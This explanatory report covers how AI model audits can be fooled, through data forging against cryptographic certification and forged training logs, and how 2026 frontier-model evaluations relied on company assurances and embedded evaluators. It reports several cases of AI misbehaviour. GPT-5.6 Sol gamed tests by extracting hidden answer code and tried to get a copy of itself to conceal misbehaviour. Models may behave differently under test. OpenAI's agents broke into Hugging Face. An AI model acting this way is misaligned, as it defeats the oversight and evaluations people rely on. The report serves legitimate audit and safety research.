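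The attacks also worked on boosted trees. They were weaker on neural networks, where average accuracy on the employment data was 89% in the audit and 70% on fresh cases. Luck and colleagues give a mathematical proof only for decision trees and call the other evidence preliminary. They did not test language models.

An auditor may not be able to detect prepared training data with standard statistical tests. Some researchers have proposed cryptographic proofs that a provider's hidden data pass such tests, so Luck and colleagues tried Welch's t-test, which compares averages, and Levene's test, which compares how widely values spread. At the usual threshold, about 5% of honest datasets should fail by chance, but none of the prepared datasets failed.

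The prepared data resembled the audit set more closely than honest data did. For people's ages in one of the outcome classes, the t-test statistic averaged 0.003 for the prepared data and 0.65 for honest data, where zero means the average ages are identical. An auditor could treat such a close match as suspicious, but a provider that expected this could make the match slightly worse. Luck and colleagues also prove that a provider can pass any test that depends on the overall shape of the data and hardly at all on single records. They think other tests are unlikely to do better but have not ruled it out.

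### Nine published schemes

Luck and colleagues then reviewed nine published schemes for certifying models and found six at least partly exposed. They chose the nine to illustrate the field, so the proportion is weak evidence about certification schemes in general.

Three of the six are vulnerable because the provider chooses the data on which the certificate is based. Confidential-PROFITT proves a decision tree is fair on the provider's own training data and assumes the provider is honest about that data. P2NIA lets the provider generate an artificial audit set and supply the model's answers to it. Confidential-DPproof certifies private training, which raises a separate problem discussed below.

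The other three are zkCNN, ezDPS and a scheme for decision trees, which can all prove a model's accuracy. They are vulnerable if the auditor uses a public dataset, an option their papers suggest. The papers don't say clearly when the provider sees the audit set, and two of them don't formally define security for the accuracy proof.

FairProof avoids the problem because it certifies each customer's decision separately and needs no audit set. In OATH, the provider may choose the data for the first fairness proof, but a later proof covers real customers. The ninth scheme, by Kang and others, rightly requires the provider to commit to its model before the client reveals the test set. Both put down a deposit, and the provider loses its deposit if it can't prove the promised accuracy.

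Luck and colleagues stress that they have not broken the cryptography in any of these schemes. The proofs establish what their designers claimed, but that may be less than an auditor needs. Even the three schemes that withstand the attack give formal guarantees only for the cases they cover, not for the wider population.

### Commit, then sample, then prove

The remedy is to fix the model before anyone chooses the test:

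1. The provider commits to its model.
2. The auditor draws new records at random from the population and sends them to the provider.
3. The provider proves that the committed model passes on those records.

The provider can still prepare a model for the audit, but it doesn't know which cases the audit will use. This makes the audit set independent of the model, so ordinary statistics apply again.

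To certify accuracy, the auditor sets a limit on the error rate and a margin. It accepts the model if the measured error is no more than the limit plus one margin. The chance of accepting a model whose true error exceeds the limit plus two margins is then at most

2 × e^(−2 × *n* × margin²)

where *n* is the number of fresh records. The chance of rejecting a model that is within the limit has the same bound.

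If the error limit is 5%, the margin is 2 percentage points and the auditor tests 10,000 records, the auditor accepts a measured error of up to 7%. The chance that the measured error differs from the true error by more than the margin is at most 2 × e^(−2 × 10,000 × 0.02²) = 2 × e^(−8), or about 0.0007. A model with a true error above 9% therefore has less than one chance in 1,000 of passing, however the provider built it.

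Halving the margin takes four times as many records. With 40,000 records, the auditor could accept a measured error rate of up to 6% and rule out true error rates above 7% with the same confidence. With only 1,000, the margin would be about 0.063, and the auditor could rule out only true error rates above roughly 18%.

These figures are conservative because the formula has to hold for every possible error rate. With 10,000 records and a pass mark of 7%, a standard calculation shows that even a model with a true error rate of 8% would pass fewer than one in 1,000 audits.

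Demographic parity needs more data because the auditor has to estimate two approval rates. Luck and colleagues set the pass mark two margins above the limit, and the largest gap that might go undetected is two margins above that. The bound becomes 4 × e^(−2 × *m* × margin²), where *m* is the size of the smaller group. With 10,000 people in each group, a limit of 0.05 and a margin of 0.02, the auditor accepts a measured gap of up to 0.09 and rules out true gaps above 0.13.

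The sample in the running example is far too small for this. With 200 applicants per group, the margin would have to be about 0.105 even if the auditor tolerated a 5% risk of error. The pass mark would then be about 0.26, so the lender with a gap of 0.15 would pass.

The bound also covers only a single attempt. A lender that fails could commit to a slightly different model and ask for another sample. Since about one in fifty random samples of 400 misses a gap of 0.15, a lender with fifty attempts would have a nearly two-in-three chance of passing at least once under the plain pass-or-fail rule. The auditor therefore has to limit the number of attempts or publish the failures.

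### Why public and reused test sets fail

This protocol fails if the test set is public, because the provider can download it before committing. A private test set has the same weakness after its first use, because the provider then has the records and could also pass them on to another company.

A provider that knows part of the audit set can distort the result. Suppose 5,000 of the auditor's 10,000 records come from an earlier audit, and the provider's model gets all of them right. If the model is wrong about 14% of new cases, its measured error would be about 7%, and it would often pass. In the experiments by Luck and colleagues, attacks on accuracy and fairness had an effect even when the provider knew only a small fraction of the audit set.

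Luck and colleagues conclude that an audit is unlikely to be secure if it uses a public test set, or if it reuses a test set and the provider has already learned a substantial part of it. They add that companies auditing a supplier's model typically show the supplier the test data, and that nothing requires the supplier to finalise its model first.

They see three ways to avoid this. The auditor can collect fresh data for every audit, which is slow and expensive when someone has to determine the right answers. It can use secure computation to hide the records from the provider during the audit, and enclaves could serve the same purpose. Or it can audit the decisions that real users receive, as OATH does.

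Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the audit set in a larger pool. This helps less, because the provider knows the pool and a flexible model could fit all of it.

### Why certified private training remains unsolved

Some audits check how a provider trained its model rather than what the model decides. A hospital might promise patients that nobody can work out from its model whether their records were in the training data. The usual standard for such promises is *differential privacy*. It requires that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^*ε*, apart from a small allowance. A smaller *ε* means stronger privacy. To meet this standard, the provider limits each record's influence during training and adds random noise. The noise makes the model less accurate, so a provider has a reason to add less than it claims.

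An auditor can't tell from queries alone whether a provider kept this promise. Bell, Thudi and colleagues prove in *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) that a provider could build a model with a secret trigger that reveals the training data. Anyone without the secret key would see only normal behaviour, however many queries they sent.

Checking training has become much faster. For logistic regression on data the size of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Bell and colleagues needed 3 hours on a laptop to certify privacy, compared with about 100 hours for an earlier method. Their method is faster because checking that a solution is nearly optimal can be easier than finding it. The guarantee covers convex problems, where every local optimum is also a global one, so it doesn't extend to neural networks in general.

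For language models, Ge, Qu and colleagues (*Towards TEE-Certified DP*, 2026) use an enclave on an ordinary processor to add the noise and recheck a random sample of the graphics chips' work. This increased training time by 4.4% to 14.9%, whereas training entirely inside the enclave took eight to nine times as long. The checks can miss occasional cheating, but in the attacks the researchers tried, cheating in fewer than 50 steps brought the provider little or no benefit.

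Both methods check that the provider followed the procedure. Luck and colleagues show that a provider can follow it and still break its promise, because the procedure protects each record rather than each person. If one patient's record appears ten times in the training data, the limit for that patient can rise from e^*ε* to e^(10*ε*), and the proof of training would still be valid. With *ε* = 1, the limit rises from a factor of 2.7 to about 22,000.

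Sampling after the commitment doesn't solve this, because the auditor would need to check the training data, which has to come from the provider. The method by Bell and colleagues likewise has the provider commit to its own training examples. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) gives providers a way to prove how well their models should handle new data, but it explicitly excludes providers that choose or forge the committed dataset.

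Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their record with a personal key. The provider would then prove that every record carries a different person's signature, which would expose duplicates. They have not built such a system or shown that it would stop other kinds of forged records, and they leave both to future research.

### Another meaning of "data forging"

Luck and colleagues call their attack data forging, and an earlier version of their paper was titled *Data Forging Attacks on Cryptographic Model Certification*. In their attack, the provider does train on the committed data. Other researchers use the same term for a different deception, in which a provider lies about which data it trained on, perhaps to deny using a copyrighted book or to pretend that it has deleted someone's record.

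The evidence for such a claim is a training log, which lists the model's weights after each step and the batch of records used for it. An outsider can repeat a step and compare the results, but has to allow for small rounding differences. A forger tries to replace a batch containing the disputed record with one that changes the weights by almost the same amount.

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, tested whether existing attacks could stay within this tolerance. They trained four small models, of 1,601 to 5.7 million parameters, and repeated the training steps. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, honest repetitions on the same hardware differed by no more than about one millionth. When the forger had to replace a whole batch, the error was at least 10,000 times the largest honest error. In bfloat16, a less precise number format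 common in AI training, it was still about 100 times the largest honest error.

Replacing one record is easier in a large batch because the other records dominate the result. With bfloat16 and batches of 100, the error from a forged step was sometimes no larger than the error from an honest one. But results varied greatly with the record and the stage of training, and in other settings the forged error could be nearly 100,000 times the honest level. A forger also has to replace the record every time it appears, usually once per pass through the data. One poor replacement could expose the forgery if the checker repeats that step.

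All this depends on the checker choosing the right tolerance. Suliman and colleagues describe a checker whose graphics card produces errors of about 10⁻⁸. A log recorded honestly on another type of card might differ by 10⁻⁶, so a strict tolerance would reject it. A looser tolerance would accept it but leave more room for a forger.

A perfect forgery would remove this difficulty for the forger. Suliman and colleagues prove that such a forgery is impossible for a common type of neural network if each batch contains one record. Larger batches can have infinitely many exact substitutes, but most contain impossible values, such as pixels outside the permitted range. Suliman and colleagues suspect that finding a valid substitute is computationally infeasible, but they have not proved it.

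Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, reach a similar conclusion by calculating how rare suitable replacements are. For a broad class of models, they show that the share of possible records that would work shrinks rapidly as the checker becomes stricter, and that a randomly drawn record is very unlikely to work. They infer that forged records would look unusual and that statistical tests could find them. An auditor shouldn't rely too heavily on that inference, because Luck and colleagues passed such tests in their own setting, although their provider could choose all its training data and didn't have to reproduce an existing log.

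A provider has less opportunity to forge a log if it must commit to each entry during training. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that records a compact fingerprint of the weights and data at every step, links the entries cryptographically, and repeats a random sample of steps. With this system, training a model with 2 billion parameters took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. In practice, the system relies on the provider being unable to tamper with a protected program running on the provider's own machines.

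A truthful log could also help detect a provider that fits its model to a known audit set, because a search of the log would find any exact copies of the audit records used in training. The provider might evade the search by altering the copies slightly, so auditors would still need fresh test data.

### What a commitment to weights leaves out

Fresh test data and an accurate training log don't protect users from changes outside the committed weights. A provider can keep the same weights and give a chatbot a new system prompt, or add a filter that replaces some of the model's answers. A proof that the committed weights produced an answer remains valid in both cases, because it treats the prompt as part of the input and doesn't cover the filter. The provider can commit to the prompt and the filter too, but it then needs a new commitment whenever it changes either one.

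Each new version of the model needs its own audit on fresh records, so updates add to the number of records required. A company that updated its model every month and followed the example above would need 120,000 fresh records a year.

The population can also change while the model stays the same. The bound from Luck and colleagues assumes that future cases come from the same population as the audit set. Suppose the lender approves 80% of high earners and 30% of low earners in both groups. If half of group A and 44% of group B are high earners, the approval rates are 55% and 52%. The gap is 0.03, which is within the limit. Now suppose a large employer closes and the share of high earners in group B falls to 30%. That group's approval rate drops to 45% and the gap grows to 0.10, even though the lender has changed nothing and every proof still verifies.

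Finally, some language models may behave differently when an input looks like a test, and a commitment can't reveal this because the same weights produce both kinds of behaviour.

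## What do audits of the most capable AI models rely on in 2026?

The best-documented audits of leading AI models rely on contracts, written statements from the company and, since October 2026, outside researchers who work in the company's offices. They use almost no cryptography. Even the enclave trials with Google DeepMind did not verify that the tested model was the one customers use.

### What the auditor takes on trust at each level

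Brundage and colleagues sort audits of the most capable AI models into four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. The auditor has to take less on trust at each higher level.

| Level | What the auditor still takes on trust | Link between audited and deployed model | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Most of the company's statements | None | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | That the company is not actively deceiving the auditor, and that the parts it examined are typical | Statistical signature | $1 million or more |
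| AAL-3 | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Continuous monitoring, and logs with cryptographic provenance | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | That nobody has a completely new way to evade the checks | Hardware attestation and tamper-evident logs | Several million dollars a year |

In an AAL-1 audit, the auditor spends a few weeks to a few months querying several versions of one system, some with safety filters switched off, and reads a limited set of internal documents. The auditor largely accepts the company's statements about how it trained the model. Such an audit can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, but not undisclosed systems or anything the company deliberately conceals.

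An AAL-2 audit takes months and rests mainly on direct evidence. The auditor repeats some of the company's internal tests, reads records of its decisions and interviews staff. The auditor also compares a statistical signature of the audited model with that of the deployed one, as tests for model substitution do. Those tests often miss small or carefully hidden changes, so they are better suited to finding negligence than fraud.

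AAL-3 adds cryptographic evidence of where the company's training logs and records of computing use came from, and lets the auditor examine any part of the company over several years. Even then, Brundage and colleagues expect that a very skeptical party would not rely on the result if the stakes were very high. For AAL-4, they borrow methods from arms control, with inspectors who arrive at short notice, check hardware attestations, and destroy sample chips to look for tampering. They have in mind uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety.

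In January 2026, they considered neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 feasible yet. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon, but they were unsure of both dates. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all developers of frontier models (the most capable ones) and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading companies. Some of the co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate such models. These co-authors know what is practical, but their organisations would benefit if companies bought more audits.

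The tools at the top two levels are hard to build because they have to cover a whole company's training runs, chips and deployments. A digest of one model file needs no new technology, and a company could publish one as part of an AAL-1 audit.

### GPT-5 and the assurance checklist

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that studies whether AI models could cause catastrophic harm by acting on their own. According to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it access to their models and free usage.

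OpenAI gave METR a first checkpoint of GPT-5 (a version of the model saved during training) on 10 July 2025. METR delivered preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Four weeks was generous by the standards of the time. METR did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week, and the UK's AI Security Institute received Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its launch.

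A test can underestimate a model for reasons an outsider can't see. The company might have trained the model to hide its reasoning, or withheld a tool that makes it perform much better. METR therefore asked OpenAI to answer an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that the measurements were not misleading.

Readers of the public GPT-5 report could not see exactly what OpenAI had assured METR of. Sato, a METR staff member, said the public version left out the specific wording of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about the interim report. Sato said these omissions did not affect METR's conclusions.

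METR's November 2025 report on a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, summarizes OpenAI's assurances in more detail. OpenAI stated that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, and that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. It also stated that it had shared every technique it knew of that would drastically improve the model's performance, and that it knew of no evidence that would directly contradict METR's main results. METR assumed these statements were true and did not verify them independently.

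A proof of training could in principle support the statement about training pressure, but no proof could support the one about contrary evidence, because it concerns what OpenAI's employees know. An auditor can test that second statement only by talking to the employees or reading what they write to one another.

None of the assurances in the published summary concerns which version users would get. METR evaluated GPT-5-thinking, as Sato confirmed, but a GPT-5 user might not have reached that model at all. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that sends each question either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasons for longer, and smaller versions take over when a user reaches a usage limit. OpenAI kept retraining the router after release. A digest of GPT-5-thinking's weights would not have shown which model answered a user's question. Testing the stronger model was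 still sensible, because METR was looking for dangerous abilities.

METR also left a wide enough margin that testing a slightly different checkpoint would not have changed its conclusion. It measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max this was about 2 hours 42 minutes. METR's deliberately pessimistic forecast for the best model OpenAI might have by April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes, and it considered even 20 hours too short for the catastrophes it was assessing.

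The margin did not protect against a hidden breakthrough, which METR said it could not rule out. On that question, METR depended on assurances from OpenAI, including a statement that the measured abilities fit the trend in computing power.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

By June 2026 OpenAI was giving METR better access, but the measurements had become much less useful. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning, and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. This access resembles AAL-1, which also gives the auditor several variants of a model and its reasoning.

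Evaluators often want an unreleased version of a model with fewer safeguards, because they need to know what the model could do if its safeguards failed. OpenAI (2026) explains that some tests of hacking ability use lowered safeguards and do not show how the public version ordinarily behaves. A commitment for such an audit would have to cover the final checkpoint, the version with fewer safeguards, and the filters that separate them. Otherwise a company could get a reassuring result from a weakened version of the model and present it as an upper limit for the product.

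METR's summary of the evaluation mentions no digest and no later check that customers received the tested checkpoint. It relies on OpenAI's statement that the checkpoint was final. Testing a checkpoint described as final was still an improvement on testing only early ones. OpenAI had also given outside assessors of its earlier o3 model both early checkpoints and candidates for the final release, according to its response to a Future of Life Institute survey (2025).

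METR had more trouble with the model's cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (95% interval: 13 to 11,400 hours) when it discarded the attempts with cheating. METR did not consider any of these figures reliable.

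METR still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, based mainly on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. METR had the right checkpoint, as far as anyone knows, but relied on OpenAI for part of the most important evidence.

OpenAI also told METR about incidents from its internal use of the model, including the model's attempts to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR took the disclosure as a good sign, since a company that catches and reports such behaviour would probably notice worse. But it warned that a future model with fewer such incidents might have learned to avoid detection. Determining whether that model behaves better or hides its misbehaviour would require deep access to OpenAI's internal systems, which an ordinary pre-release test does not provide.

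OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's text. According to METR, both sides understood informally that the review was about confidential information, and METR didn't change any conclusions because of the review. OpenAI still had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR wrote that the evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight".

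Three months later, Anthropic had similar influence over a summary of METR's tests of Claude Opus 5.5. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR had ten business days of API access and did not try to establish whether Anthropic had complied with its own safety thresholds (METR, 2026).

An auditor's report can be critical even when the company has a right of review. In May 2026, METR (2026) published its assessment of a section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic also gave METR the full text of another report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the redactions in the public version, so readers know that an outsider has seen the missing passages.

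### METR's staff inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had received company computers, office space and access to internal systems, roughly matching what its own risk assessment teams have. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or details of the model's architecture.

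Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories defined beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). METR has promised that its report will describe the scope of its work and the limits on its access, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

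Anthropic reserves these terms for its top tier of evaluators, which includes only METR. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but can also publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, examine a narrow question and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish, so METR's terms may partly reflect hard bargaining.

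With this kind of access, an auditor no longer depends on a single checkpoint that the company has picked. METR's staff can ask colleagues which models the company uses internally and follow up on odd answers. They may also be able to look at deployment records. But Anthropic has announced no procedure for checking that customers get a particular audited version. Because METR can't access the architecture, it would probably have to use Anthropic's own tools for such a check and trust their output.

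Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that this comparison weakens Anthropic's case. He says "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", since large banks get whole teams with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Banks also can't choose or dismiss their examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR and gave it access voluntarily.

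### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would get employee-like access too. His promise followed a July break-in by OpenAI's AI agents into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

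METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date (training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions). It can sample checkpoints from that run and set its own priorities within the agreed scope. OpenAI acknowledged that this scope is narrower than the broad survey METR proposed in October.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions and that OpenAI's monitoring would detect the reasoning behind any attempt to do so. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

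Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them. thezvi thinks this looks much like contract work, and mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

The assessors' access can include checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But OpenAI decides much of what they see. It can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Transluce can use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has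 approved beforehand.

If an OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments had no standards yet, that it expected to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that assessors could ask to speak to additional people.

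Three safety researchers also criticised the terms, which in their view make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to. OpenAI had recently dismissed them, ostensibly for improperly sharing information in an outside collaboration. They have a grievance against the company, but they also know its systems well. Their dismissal may make current staff more careful about what they tell an assessor.

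OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless it can verify it independently or OpenAI confirms it in a formal attestation, which here means a written statement by the company, not the kind of attestation that chips produce. If OpenAI refuses to provide one, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

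| Audit | Who chose the tested version | What was withheld | Control over publication | Tie to later use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5 (August 2025) | OpenAI | From readers, the wording of the checklist | Public report with redactions | None reported |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | OpenAI | Deep access to internal systems | OpenAI could block conclusions based on non-public information | OpenAI's word that the checkpoint was final |
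| METR inside Anthropic (from October 2026) | METR, as far as its access allows | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | No veto; narrow redactions | None announced |
| Four assessors at OpenAI (from November 2026) | OpenAI, or the assessor within an agreed scope | Varies; includes Slack and, for some, unapproved staff | Varies; redactions, and for Apollo an attestation rule | None announced |

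### What the law adds

OpenAI described its agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. Statutes can go further by penalizing companies that lie to auditors or deny them access.

The EU's Digital Services Act has the strongest rules on inspection, but it applies to very large platforms and search engines rather than to AI models as such. The companies that run these services must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Article 37 requires them to give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises and to answer the auditor's questions, and forbids them to hamper or undermine the audit. Under Article 69, the European Commission can inspect their premises itself and demand explanations of their algorithms.

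A company that gives the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request can be fined up to 1% of its worldwide annual turnover. The limit rises to 6% for breaches of the Act's main duties, including those in Article 37. Lying to the private auditor would presumably count as undermining the audit, and so fall under the higher limit.

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model, or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. A provider that refuses access or supplies misleading information can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers owe these duties to the Commission, so the Act does not impose the same penalty for a false answer on METR's checklist.

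California's SB 53 forbids developers of frontier models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. The ban is not limited to published documents, so a false answer to an evaluator could plausibly violate it. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Developers may redact the documents they publish but must keep the unredacted information for five years. SB 53 gives outside auditors no right to enter a company or test a model.

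New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also lets the attorney general sue large developers over false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). New York City's experience with hiring tools suggests that the usefulness of these audits will depend heavily on whether auditors can get reliable data.

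These penalties differ enormously in size. Suppose a company with $10 billion in annual revenue could gain $20 million by hiding a bad test result, perhaps because it avoids a delay. A fine deters a company that thinks only about money if

fine × chance of getting caught > gain

Under the AI Act, the fine could be $300 million, so a chance of about one in fifteen of being caught would be enough to deter the company. Under SB 53, a single violation carries a fine of at most $1 million, so the company would come out ahead even if it were certain to be caught. In practice, it would also risk bad publicity, penalties for several violations at once, and lawsuits on other grounds. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, and the attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

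The laws are less useful when a model changes after an audit. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a new transparency report when it deploys a substantially modified version of a frontier model. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep their technical documentation up to date, and requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk AI system is substantially modified. The Digital Services Act requires a new risk assessment before a platform introduces a function that is likely to have a critical impact on the risks.

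The company usually judges first whether a change is substantial or critical. It may decide that a new system prompt or a compressed version of the weights is neither, although either change could alter the result of an audit. Neither SB 53 nor the two EU Acts require the company to publish a digest of the version that the auditor tested.

### Embedded staff and penalties, or cryptography?

Cryptography can answer only questions that someone has already specified precisely. A proof can show that a committed model gave certain answers, but not that the company ran the right test. People inside a company can notice problems that nobody thought to ask about. METR's *Updates* list two such exercises in 2026. In March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. In October, an employee of METR and an employee of Redwood Research, another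 AI safety organisation, announced the results of three weeks of similar work at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. These did not depend on which model the company was running, so even a perfect commitment to the weights would not have revealed them.

Audits can also rely on people now, while AAL-3 and AAL-4 depend on tools that are not ready. Much of the risk also arises before a company has any customers for a model. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not depend on a difference between an audited version and a deployed one. Interviews and a ban on false statements are better suited than any proof to questions about internal use and what the staff know.

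The main weakness of embedded staff is that they can read very little of what a large company produces, so they can miss important documents even if the company hides nothing. When two METR employees and a third researcher investigated the Hugging Face incident, they had a total of six days on site. According to Mother Jones, the volume of material forced them to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

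Embedding also requires the public to trust the evaluator. Readers of METR's reports can't repeat the work, and the companies choose which evaluators to admit. A leak would give the companies a reason to restrict access again. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

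A company can be penalized for lying only if someone discovers the lie. A regulator who suspects that a company swapped models after an audit would need evidence of which model the auditor tested. Without a binding commitment, that evidence may consist of the company's logs and the recollections of people who have signed confidentiality agreements.

A company could make a simple commitment by publishing a digest of its model's files, which could make both evaluators and penalties more effective. An embedded evaluator could watch the company load the model onto the servers that answer customers and compute the digest from the same files. If the company mixed a random number into the computation, the digest would not reveal the architecture that Anthropic wants to protect. The company would have to publish a new digest after each update, and the evaluator could return without warning to check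 that the servers still matched. If the company published a false digest, a prosecutor would have a written statement to test against the files.
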